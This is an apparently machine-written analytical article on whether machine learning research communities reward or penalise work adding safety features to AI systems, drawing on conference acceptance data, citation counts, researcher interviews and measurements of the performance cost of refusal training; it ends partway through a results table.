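# How AI research communities reward or penalise work that adds safety features

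## What counts as a safety feature and how researchers earn credit

Companies and university groups that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes add mechanisms whose stated purpose is to prevent harm. For example, they train a chatbot to decline requests for bomb-making instructions, filter its answers, or give a new model to a small group of testers before releasing it to the public. Like other researchers, the people who do this work want publications, jobs, money, computers and the good opinion of their colleagues. It is not obvious in advance whether safety work helps or hurts them, because a safety mechanism can make a product slower or more irritating to use but also easier to sell.

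### The definition

An explicit safety feature is a mechanism that developers add to an AI system, or to the way they release it, with the stated purpose of preventing harm. This definition includes features that don't work, such as a filter that fails to prevent anything, because reviewers, managers and users react to what they think a feature is for, often long before anyone knows whether it works.

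"AI safety" is a much wider term, and people disagree about how wide. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, says there is no widely accepted standard for what belongs in the field. Its own definition includes robustness, explainability and bias. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 accepted conference papers from 2020 to 2025, giving it a narrower definition that covered aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The model classed 2,182 of them as safety papers. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles for 2019 to 2024 from the United States alone. Part of the gap arises because Silva covered ten conferences while ETO covered all English-language articles, but the two counts clearly also differ on much of what they include as safety.

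Reliability is the property closest to safety. A reliable system does its intended job consistently, and every customer wants that, so the rewards for reliability work are weak evidence of how a community treats safety. Improving a delivery robot's vision makes it more reliable, while a switch that cuts the motors when a person comes within a metre is a safety feature. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that safety often requires robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change, but that a robustly competent system can still pursue a goal that nobody intended. Reliability also differs from capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that more capable systems do not automatically become more reliable.

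Research that only studies risk also falls outside the definition. A paper showing how to trick an image classifier may be excellent, but it adds no safety feature to the classifier. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) grouped the papers submitted to the 2020 edition of ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, by subject. The group with the highest acceptance rate, 53%, dealt with attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. Counting these papers as work on safety features could badly overstate how often papers on defences were accepted.

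An employee who objects to a launch, whether by telling a manager that the model is not ready or by resigning, has not added a safety feature, because the objection adds no mechanism. If the company installs a filter in response, the filter is the safety feature. The manager may well punish the employee for objecting, but managers also punish dissent about prices and deadlines.

### Four hard cases

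In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. People like both harmless and clever answers, so the same procedure makes a model safer and more saleable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this overlap. They computed a capability score for each of 26 chat models from twelve ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), then correlated it with two common measures of how well a model satisfies human preferences, finding correlations of 78.7% and 62.1%. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so the preference measures look much like capability benchmarks.

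RLHF has also moved out of the safety field. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on it in a large preprint archive in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to RLHF becoming standard practice. General preference training therefore does not count as a safety feature, but training a model to decline dangerous requests does. Work that developers announce as serving both purposes is mixed, and is poor evidence either way. Ren and colleagues would instead count goals that researchers can show, by measurement, to be separate from capability. Their test is better at catching safetywashing, the presentation of a capability gain as safety progress, but nobody can apply it until those measurements exist.

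**A classifier that only blocks requests** is a separate program that scores each request and stops those it rates as dangerous. It counts as a safety feature because it is part of the system people use, even though the model itself is unchanged and the danger would return if the classifier were removed. It may also be the cleanest available test of whether safety work itself earns credit, because the classifier gives users no new ability and any credit its builders earn therefore cannot be for capability.

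**A decision to withhold a model** is a mechanism only in a loose sense, but it resembles a staged release that stops before the first stage, so it would be odd to count one and not the other. It counts if the people with authority over the release make the decision and give harm as the reason. Shelving a model because it costs too much to run does not count, though outsiders will sometimes struggle to tell the real reason. Credit is an unusual problem here because outsiders cannot download, test or build on an unreleased model.

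A benchmark that tests whether a model could help someone make a pathogen prevents nothing by itself. It is research on risk, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that much of AI safety research goes into evaluating risks. The benchmark becomes part of a safety feature when a company ties its results to an action. Silva describes how frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, publish frameworks with thresholds for weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, and with triggers that oblige the company to act. Researchers can earn academic credit for a benchmark whether or not any company uses it this way, because the conference NeurIPS has a separate track for evaluations and datasets (NeurIPS, *Call For Papers 2026*).

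### How credit works in machine learning

Credit is whatever a research community gives for work it values. In machine learning, much of it starts at a few large conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which play the role that journals play in other sciences. About three reviewers score each paper, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs their scores and recommends a decision. Area chairs have discretion. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the program chairs say they often accepted papers that an area chair defended against the reviewers, and rejected some with high scores. They accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, or 24.5%.

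Luck plays a large part in whether a paper is accepted. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. Both times the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. A researcher therefore learns very little about what the field thinks of safety from having one safety paper rejected, because only a difference across many papers could show that.

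Accepted papers also help researchers get funding and jobs. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) observes that winning and keeping research funding often requires frequent publication at top conferences. Hiring committees look at the same publications, and they use citations, the number of times later papers refer to a researcher's work, as a rough measure of influence. Past acceptance is even starting to affect who can submit. Arbuzov and colleagues describe an ICLR rule for 2027 that restricts submissions by authors who have never published at a major conference.

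Researchers can also earn credit through leaderboards, public tables that rank models by benchmark score. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with computer scientists about them. All three participants who worked on language said that reviewers expect a comparison with the best current models. Researchers in human-computer interaction faced no such demand, and in systems and privacy research a paper's contribution depends on formal guarantees. Three people is a tiny sample, but if they are right, a safety feature that lowers a model's performance (a loss called the safety tax) starts at a disadvantage in language research that it wouldn't have in privacy research.

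Safety is also awkward to prove. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while safety research must demonstrate what nobody can make it do. A score of 99.9% wins a leaderboard, but for a safety filter, the 0.1% of cases it gets wrong matter most.

Inside companies, managers hand out promotions, staff and computing power. Training and testing large models takes many expensive chips, so a team without an allocation of computing power cannot run its experiments. Academics also run short of computing power. One participant in *The Trust Paradox* complained of lacking the resources of a researcher at Google, and reviewers in that participant's field sometimes asked why authors had not used larger models that no university budget could cover.

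### Four audiences

Researchers in academic machine learning earn credit through paper acceptances, citations, prizes and university posts. AI companies reward researchers with salaries, promotion and computing power, and they also decide whether a feature reaches the public.

The makers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that others can run and change them. Developers who use these models have few jobs or grants to offer, but they can reward the makers by downloading the models, recommending them and releasing improved versions. They can also penalise a safety feature they dislike by trying to train it out of the model.

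The AI safety community consists of researchers and funders concerned mainly with loss of control, misuse and catastrophe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose worries *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned into a technical agenda. This community gives grants, fellowships and esteem, and its money comes from a few funders. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a count of papers at the three big conferences, found that 120 safety papers named Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgments, while 10 named the next philanthropic funder. Only about 600 of some 2,300 safety papers had a verified link to any safety organisation or funder on the study's list. Even allowing for missed links, most researchers who write safety papers seem to earn their living elsewhere.

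The same refusal method can win a conference prize, annoy a product manager, be removed from every open-weight copy of the model and seem irrelevant to safety researchers. No one can therefore check the claim that "AI researchers reward safety" until the speaker says which researchers.

### Reward and penalty are comparisons

A community rewards a safety feature if work that includes it earns more credit than similar work without it, and penalises the feature if such work earns less. Let Y(1) be the credit a project would earn with the feature and Y(0) the credit the same project would earn without it. The effect of the feature is Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers can observe only one of these for any project, so they must estimate the other.

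Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Association between author metadata and acceptance*, show how to do this for a different question, whether area chairs favour authors from prestigious institutions. They took 5,313 borderline ICLR submissions and paired papers from high-ranking institutions with others that were similar in features such as topic and reviewers' ratings. This approximates the ideal experiment, which would put randomly chosen names on papers that reviewers had already scored. Papers from the high-ranking institutions had slightly lower odds of acceptance (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00), which the researchers treat as weak evidence.

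The effect of a safety feature on how a paper is received is harder to study than the effect of the names on it. Researchers can change the names without altering the text, but removing the filter from a paper about a filter would leave nothing to evaluate. They have to compare it with a different paper, such as one on a similarly ingenious training method that improves a model's arithmetic, and someone has to judge what counts as similar ingenuity.

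*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers and found that the same score led to different decisions in different topics. Around a score of 5.0, the average acceptance rate was 52.6% in the five most favoured topics and 6.6% in the five least favoured, though in 2026 the median gap between two topics at that score was only about 6 percentage points. One of the three areas that did worst was a 2024 category labelled "Societal/Fairness", which is at most a hint that safety work is penalised. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) gives the category's full name as "Societal Considerations including Fairness, Safety, Privacy", so safety papers were only part of it. Xu and colleagues also warn that the label may have been ambiguous and that equal scores do not imply equal quality.

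Growth in the number of safety papers is even weaker evidence of how research communities reward work that adds safety features. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* puts safety's share of accepted papers at 0.3% in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. The count excludes rejected papers, so it can't show whether safety papers are accepted less often than others. If a conference receives 1,000 papers, 100 of them on safety, and accepts 20 of the safety papers and 230 of the rest, safety makes up 8% of the programme even though its acceptance rate is 20%, against 26% for other papers. Most of the papers in the count also don't describe safety features. Of the 2,328 papers, 657 are on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, compared with 199 on safeguards and 53 on monitoring.

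Even when rejections are known, the acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, an official rate of 27.4%. The rate rises to 38.9% if we exclude papers that authors withdrew or organisers rejected early. If safety authors withdraw more readily than others after poor reviews, safety papers could have a lower acceptance rate than other papers by the first measure and a higher one by the second. Citation counts also need a comparison. ETO's page gives an average of 48.1 citations per American safety article, which is hard to interpret without the average for other American AI articles of the same age.

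A famous resignation is weak evidence of how a field treats safety work, because it is a single case that reached the public for being dramatic. People who build a filter, get promoted and stay do not make the news, and neither do most people who leave other teams. Angry threads about a model that refuses too much are also unrepresentative, since satisfied users rarely start threads. Finding out whether the refusals reduced the model's use would require comparing it with a similar model that refuses less.

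The evidence on these questions comes from counts, interviews and surveys, and case histories. Counts of papers, citations or downloads can show how large a difference is if they include a comparison group, but they seldom show why it arose. Interviews and surveys can show what people believe their colleagues and managers reward, though the answers depend on who agrees to talk and what they are willing to admit. These beliefs matter even when they are wrong, because people use them to choose projects. A case history can follow one decision through a company and show who wanted the safety feature, who paid for it and what happened to them afterwards, but it can't show how often such outcomes occur.

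## Publication, citation and what papers are praised for

In 2019 the three big machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted a total of nine papers on AI safety. In 2026 ICLR and ICML accepted 999, with NeurIPS still to come. This growth may partly be a reward for safety work, but the number of accepted papers depends on how many people write about safety as well as on what reviewers think of the results.

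### The growth of safety papers

Both figures come from the 2026 count of conference papers, which covered all 55,794 papers in the main programmes of the three conferences since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: general capabilities; ethics and fairness; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; and AI safety, which here meant work on the most capable models and on systems that pursue unintended goals.

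| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The sharpest change came between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers more than tripled while the conferences grew by about a third. This was probably partly because chatbots had just become something any researcher could study. The share of safety papers kept rising in 2026, even though ICLR's overall acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27%.

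The team also searched the full text of the safety papers for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a link to one of them. The team could retrieve 954 papers from 2026, and 150 of those (16%) had a link. By this measure, papers with no such link account for about 85% of the growth from 2019 to 2026. The team thinks it missed around a tenth of affiliations, which would barely change the result.

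Many of the safety papers have authors from large AI companies. Across all years, Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Companies led far fewer. Google DeepMind led 42, slightly fewer than MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, with 48, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46. The team applied a stricter standard when crediting companies with the lead than when crediting other organisations, so that order means little.

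The large number of outsiders is the best evidence in the count that safety work brings ordinary academic rewards. A doctoral student with no safety grant depends on the same conferences as everyone else, and presumably wouldn't choose a subject that reliably got papers rejected. But an average chance of acceptance would be enough to attract that student, because the subject has plenty of unanswered questions and models that anyone can download.

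The count also depends on how authors present their work, because the language model classified papers from their titles and abstracts alone. Someone who would have called a paper "robustness" in 2019 may call much the same paper "safety" in 2026, and this would raise the count. If many authors did so, it would suggest that they expect the word to help them, but not that more people were building safety features. The team concedes that the boundaries with fairness and with research on false answers are unclear. It also left out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears.

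### A rising share with a flat acceptance rate

The count leaves out rejected papers, and a simple identity shows what is missing as a result:

share of accepted papers = share of submissions × (acceptance rate for safety papers ÷ acceptance rate for all papers)

Only the fraction in brackets has anything to do with how reviewers treat safety.

Safety papers can take up a larger share of a conference's programme even if reviewers don't become more favourable to them. An invented conference receives 10,000 papers in its first year, 40 of them on safety, and accepts a quarter of the safety papers and a quarter of the rest. Safety papers make up 10 of the 2,500 accepted, or 0.4%. Some years later it receives 20,000 papers, 1,600 of them on safety, and accepts them at the same rates. Safety papers now make up 400 of the 5,000 accepted, or 8%, which is twenty times the earlier share. If reviewers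 had turned against the subject and accepted only a fifth of the safety papers in the later year, the share would still have risen, to 6.5%.

The identity also limits how much of the real growth reviewers could have caused. According to the team, the three conferences accepted between 20 and 30% of submissions throughout the period. If safety papers were accepted at the usual rate in 2019, accepting every safety paper in 2026 would have multiplied their share of accepted papers by at most five. That share rose about 25-fold, so safety's share of submissions must have risen at least fivefold, and probably by much more, since no conference accepts everything on a subject. The argument fails only if reviewers in 2019 rejected safety papers far more often than others. That is possible, because only nine were accepted and the number rejected is unknown.

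A research area can grow quickly without its papers becoming more likely to be accepted. Xu and colleagues report that ICLR submissions on datasets and benchmarks grew by 459% between 2024 and 2026, while the area's acceptance rate fell by 3.6 percentage points. Across all of ICLR's official subject areas, they found almost no correlation between an area's growth in submissions and the change in its acceptance rate (−0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1). Conferences have mostly handled growth by accepting more papers. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found that ICLR's acceptance rate stayed between 26 and 33% from 2017 to 2025, although submissions rose from 489 to 11,663.

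### Acceptance rates by subject

ICLR is the best source of rejected papers for this comparison, because it publishes them with their reviews. NeurIPS publishes reviews only if the authors agree, and they rarely do when their paper is rejected. For 2024, Xu and colleagues found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted NeurIPS papers and only 268 rejected ones.

Acceptance rates at ICLR clearly vary by subject. Xu and colleagues sorted papers from 2021 to 2026 into 146 overlapping topics. The overall acceptance rate was 30.4%, but rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs. With so many topics, some will look unusual by luck, so the researchers applied several corrections. Nineteen topics still differed from the average under the strictest one.

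Of the topics they print rates for, the closest to safety is hallucination mitigation, which aims to stop language models from stating falsehoods. In 2025, ICLR accepted 41.0% of these papers, compared with 32.2% for the whole conference. There were only 39 of them, so the difference amounts to three or four more acceptances than an average topic would have had. In 2026 there were 108 papers and almost no difference, with 28.7% accepted compared with 28.5% for the conference. This work is also closer to reliability than to safety, because a model that states fewer falsehoods is a better product for nearly every customer.

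The evidence is less clear for ICLR's 2024 societal considerations category, which Xu and colleagues place among the three most disadvantaged areas. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), a study of whether language models could replace reviewers, reports a 30% acceptance rate for the category. Its figures for the whole conference give a rate of 31% (2,235 of 7,158 papers), so the category was close to the average.

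The two studies cover almost the same number of papers for 2024, so they probably include much the same submissions. Xu and colleagues may have meant acceptance relative to reviewers' scores. If papers on societal considerations received good scores, the conference could have accepted them at an ordinary rate and still accepted fewer than their scores predicted. That would suggest reluctance among area chairs rather than reviewers. This is a guess, though, and a category that mixes privacy with fairness and safety couldn't settle the question anyway.

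*From Replication to Redesign* used a language model to compare papers in pairs and ranked the papers from the results. The model would have accepted 51% of the papers on societal considerations, far more than the human reviewers did. It would also have accepted 56% of robotics papers, where humans accepted 32%, and only 12% of papers on learning theory, where humans accepted 50%. The researchers suggest that language models may favour work with an obvious practical use and may handle difficult mathematics poorly. Either explanation seems more likely than human reviewers having overlooked good safety papers out of prejudice.

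Even if safety papers had a clear advantage, novelty could explain it, because reviewers seem to prefer new subjects. Xu and colleagues compared ten fast-growing topics, such as using language models to judge other models' answers, with ten older topics that were growing slowly or shrinking. In 2025, ICLR accepted 40.5% of papers on the new topics and 27.5% of those on the old ones. In 2026 the gap narrowed, with acceptance rates of 32.5% and 24.6%. Much of the work on safety features is also new, so comparing a paper on monitoring AI agents with one on image segmentation would not separate a preference for safety from a preference for novelty. It would be fairer to compare the safety paper with one on an equally new topic unrelated to safety.

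Running the classifier from the conference count on ICLR's rejected papers as well as its accepted ones would be fairly easy and would make a much better study than any of these. If safety's share at ICLR in 2026 was close to the 8.3% average, the conference accepted around 440 safety papers, which implies about 1,500 safety submissions at an ordinary acceptance rate. That is enough to detect a gap of roughly three percentage points between the acceptance rates of safety papers and other papers. A smaller gap would be hard to distinguish from chance, but would also matter little to an author deciding what to work on.

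### Citations and prizes

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, reports that safety articles had received an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles. It counts about 45,000 safety articles and finds that their annual output grew by 312% over the period. It also finds that safety made up 2% of AI research, the same share as in an earlier edition, which Semafor reported first.

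A 75% advantage in citations is evidence against the idea that the field ignores safety research. But the subject may not be the reason for the advantage, because safety articles also differ from other AI articles in where they come from. In the earlier edition, 5% of American AI papers were on safety and only 1% of Chinese ones, so safety research was disproportionately American. ETO found that 30% of all safety articles had American authors, compared with 44% of the most cited tenth. The biggest producers were Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, whose papers probably attract attention on any subject. The advantage might shrink considerably in a comparison of Stanford's safety papers with its other AI papers.

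Article age probably has the opposite effect. The safety literature was growing quickly, and if it grew faster than AI research as a whole, its articles were younger on average and had less time to be cited. A few very highly cited papers can also skew an average. ETO's figures are not adjusted for any of this, so they are better evidence against a large general penalty than for a reward of any particular size.

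ETO's definition of safety research is broad enough to include explainability, so a paper on explaining a medical classifier's decisions to doctors could count. People with no interest in preventing catastrophe or misuse may cite such a paper often. ETO also trained a machine learning model to find the articles, and says that the model sometimes includes articles it shouldn't. The average of 28 is therefore weak evidence of how often papers that describe a filter, a monitor or a refusal method are cited.

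The breadth of ETO's definition is also why the difference between its 2% and the conference count's 8.3% should not be read as growth. ETO measured a wide class of safety articles as a share of all AI research with an English title and abstract, whereas the conference count measured a narrow class as a share of the papers at three selective conferences. From 2019 to 2023, which both studies cover, the conference count found 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or 0.9%, less than half of ETO's share. Semafor adds that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of the safety papers in the conference count. A funder of safety research may welcome a finding that there is too little of it, but ETO's broad definition, if anything, made the share larger.

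Whether a paper is accepted can also have little to do with how often it is cited. Huang examined 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 to see whether reviewers could recognise papers that later changed the direction of research. Huang measured influence by comparing the work each paper built on with the work that later built on it. Reviewers' scores had practically no correlation with this measure (at most 0.005 in either direction), and accepted and rejected papers had almost the same average influence. The measure covered only 62% of the papers, and rejected papers that never appeared elsewhere were the most likely to be missing, so the rejected papers in the comparison were probably better than rejected papers in general. Huang also cites an earlier analysis of ICLR, for 2017 to 2020, which found only a weak correlation between scores and citations. A safety paper's citations are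 therefore a poor guide to how reviewers treated it, since reviewers could be unenthusiastic about a subject that other researchers cite heavily, or the reverse.

Prizes are a more visible form of credit. ICLR gave one of its three 2025 Outstanding Paper awards to *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which concerns safety training that affects little more than the first few words of a model's answer. The committee began with 36 papers that area chairs had recommended or reviewers had scored exceptionally well, and ranked the finalists on criteria including theoretical insight, practical impact, writing and experimental rigour.

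The award shows that work on a safety feature can reach the top of the field, but not that safety has an advantage there. Safety papers made up 6.1% of the three conferences' programmes in 2025, so three papers picked at random would have had about a one in six chance of including at least one on safety. None of the criteria mentions safety by name. A paper about preventing harm could score well on practical impact, but it could also win by explaining something surprising about how models learn.

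### The merits that papers claim

The strengths researchers point out to reviewers are a clue to what they think the field rewards. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, analysed 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and recorded the qualities presented as desirable in each. She found 67 of these values. Performance was the most common, followed by building on past work, generalisation (working on data or tasks the system hasn't seen before) and efficiency. Novelty came sixth. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, report that performance was among the values in 87% of the 100 papers, a figure from the 2021 version of the analysis.

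The 87% doesn't show that praising performance gets a paper cited, because all the papers in Birhane's sample were highly cited and there were no rarely cited papers to compare them with. If 87% of uncited papers also contain praise for their own performance, then such praise doesn't bring citations. The sample also predates ChatGPT and most of the safety features that people argue about today. The analysis does establish that the field's most admired papers shared a style of argument, and that a newcomer who imitated them would learn to lead with performance.

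*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Three of the researchers read a sample of 100 abstracts and settled on ten values. Two of the researchers then labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, and the team built word lists to detect each value automatically. On sentences held back for testing, the lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. That is accurate enough to compare whole subfields, but not to judge a single paper.

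AI subfields such as computer vision stood out for emphasising performance, generalisation and novelty. Researchers in operating systems and computer architecture emphasised efficiency and performance, while those in human-computer interaction and computing ethics said less about novelty and more about openness. Because merits differ across computer science, a safety paper that looks weak to a computer vision reviewer might look respectable to someone in a neighbouring field.

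Safety is not one of the ten values. A claim to prevent harm would have to go under "fairness, bias, privacy and ethics" or "societal implications". The team chose values that were popular, which suggests that claims to prevent harm were not common in the abstracts it sampled. That may have changed since 2022, when the sample ends and when only 1% of papers at the three big conferences were on safety. But abstracts in AI subfields mentioned seven of the ten values more often over the decade, so any increase in safety claims since 2022 could be part of a general tendency for authors to say more about the merits of their work.

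The emphasis on performance need not count against safety features, even though a model that refuses some requests may do worse on ordinary tests. *Research Borderlands* (2025), which reuses the ten values to study how research communities write, defines performance as the effectiveness or success rate of a method, often measured against existing approaches. A filter that stops 95% of attacks where the best earlier filter stopped 90% performs better by this definition. A paper on the filter can report that improvement in its abstract, just as a paper on a better image classifier would, and reviewers can compare the two numbers without having any opinion about safety.

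This culture disfavours safety work that produces no number, or a number nobody trusts. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a benchmark for whether a system is ethical is impossible in principle, because people disagree about what is right and there is no neutral standard to measure against. If they are correct, researchers who try to make a system ethical in that broad sense can't compete on benchmark scores, the evidence the field prefers. The argument is much weaker against narrow features. People may disagree about when a chatbot should decline to discuss suicide, but few dispute that it should refuse to give instructions for making nerve gas, and researchers can count how often it gives them.

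They also say in their paper that building a larger dataset is relatively cheap, while filtering it, or removing toxic behaviour from the models trained on it, is expensive. A researcher who spends part of a fixed budget on filtering will have less left for the experiments that reviewers expect. They add that most new methods in language processing are introduced without any test for bias. This suggests that reviewers do not regularly demand such tests.

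None of these studies compares the merits a paper claims with the credit it receives. Jiang and colleagues propose, as future work, checking whether values correlate with citations and funding. Until someone does, the abstracts are mostly evidence of what authors believe will impress their readers. Authors who have been through review many times are probably decent judges of this, but they could all be copying one another.

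### What researchers say

Interviews are another way to find out what holds researchers back. In February and March 2022 an interviewer spoke to 97 machine learning researchers, 92 of whom came from lists of people who submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. About two thirds worked only in universities. Three quarters had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what its designers intend.

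The interviewer asked some of them whether they would consider working on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of these said they would first need to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. The true proportion was probably lower, because the interviewer tended to skip the question with people who had already dismissed the risk.

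The uninterested majority said they had other priorities, interests and skills. Some wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems before taking it seriously, and others thought they were too far from the forefront of research to contribute. These answers don't suggest that reviewers were punishing safety work, but incentives may still lie behind some of them. A doctoral student's priorities depend heavily on the supervisor's grants, and their skills depend on what they have already published. The student might sincerely say "it's not my area" without noticing that incentives had steered them away from it.

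The interviewer followed up five or six months later. Among those who replied, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. Both numbers may be too high, because people were reporting back to the person who had tried to interest them. Still, the gap suggests that disbelief may not be the main obstacle to safety work. Time, training, funding and publication pressure could all plausibly explain why more of those who changed their minds didn't change what they did.

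The interviews have other weaknesses. One person, who had not conducted them, did most of the sorting of answers into themes, and nobody checked the result systematically. The interviews are also old for this subject. In 2022 the three conferences accepted 48 safety papers, about a twentieth of the 2026 figure. A researcher who wanted examples from existing systems then can now find hundreds of published ones, and a newcomer looking for a specific research question has far more to choose from. The answers are best read as a record of why people stayed out of safety research before it grew so quickly.

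More recently, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 researchers for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*. The interviews, held between March and August 2025, covered projects that use AI to help poor or neglected communities, such as homeless people and subsistence farmers. These projects are a useful analogy for safety work because the researchers also want credit for making something that benefits people outside the field, and they submit to some of the same kinds of venue.

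Several participants described reviewers' demand for novelty as an obstacle. One, early in their career, had found no suitable venue for field work and had to "smuggle it in" by writing a paper about a new method and presenting the field work as an application. Reviewers gave the application little weight, so the participant spent a lot of effort on methodological improvements that weren't really useful. One of the study's own authors admits adding trivial theorems, which proved that a problem was computationally hard, to satisfy traditionally minded reviewers. Both researchers' papers were presumably classed as contributions to method, so abstracts are an imperfect guide to what researchers care about.

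Engineering work caused a related problem. One participant observed that a doctoral student might spend months getting a system to work for a partner organisation, with no clear route to a paper, while their peers published three papers a year. Another said that if they had worried only about novelty, their partner organisation might never have used their methods. The interview sample was small, drew mainly on academics in rich countries, and included only people who had published in the area, so it missed those who gave up, perhaps because of the same pressures.

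The analogy holds best for safety features that need a lot of work and few new ideas. If an engineer halves the running time of a well-known type of filter and makes it block fewer harmless requests, users might benefit more than they would from ten new kinds of filter, but a reviewer looking for novelty could fairly ask what the idea was. The analogy is weaker for a new refusal method, which a student can test on a public model over a few weeks without persuading a charity or a hospital to take part. If reviewers treat safety work as they treated these social projects, they will reward inventing safety features much more than making existing ones work.

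## The performance cost of adding safety

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it worse at mathematics or coding, a loss known as the safety tax or alignment tax. If research communities give credit for high scores, this loss could explain why a researcher who makes a model safer might get less credit than one who leaves it unchanged.

### Measuring the tax

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax with a subtraction:

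safety tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

The score can come from any test of general ability. The tax is positive when the model's score falls and negative when it rises. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula but counts every improvement as a tax of zero, which hides cases where safety training helps.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) gives before-and-after scores for models pushed towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. At the stronger setting, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell 16.7 percentage points, from 82.2% to 65.5%. Its score on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods rose 4.7 points, from 56.4% to 61.1%. A Llama model of similar size lost only 2.3 points on the mathematics problems. The effect on performance therefore depends on both the model and the test.

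### From prompts to reasoning models

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic began to test experimentally whether aligned models would be weaker than unaligned ones. They used a very light method, placing 14 imaginary conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before whatever the user typed. On two coding tests, small models did much worse with this prompt, apparently because it confused them, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On a language test, models of every size did slightly worse.

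Askell and colleagues warned that heavier interventions might still reduce performance. Unlike prompting, training changes a model's parameters, so their prompting result is only limited evidence of how training affects performance.

The question arose again with reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. By mid-2025 there was enough work on the subject that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave the safety tax its own heading.

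### Two experiments that disagree

In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues trained a public reasoning model, s1.1-32B, to refuse harmful questions. They tried two training sets of 1,000 examples each. In the first, DirectRefusal, the model's reasoning is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the second, a sample from the *SafeChain* dataset (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons at length about each question before answering.

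The researchers measured reasoning with competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). To measure safety, they asked 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge the answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
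| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

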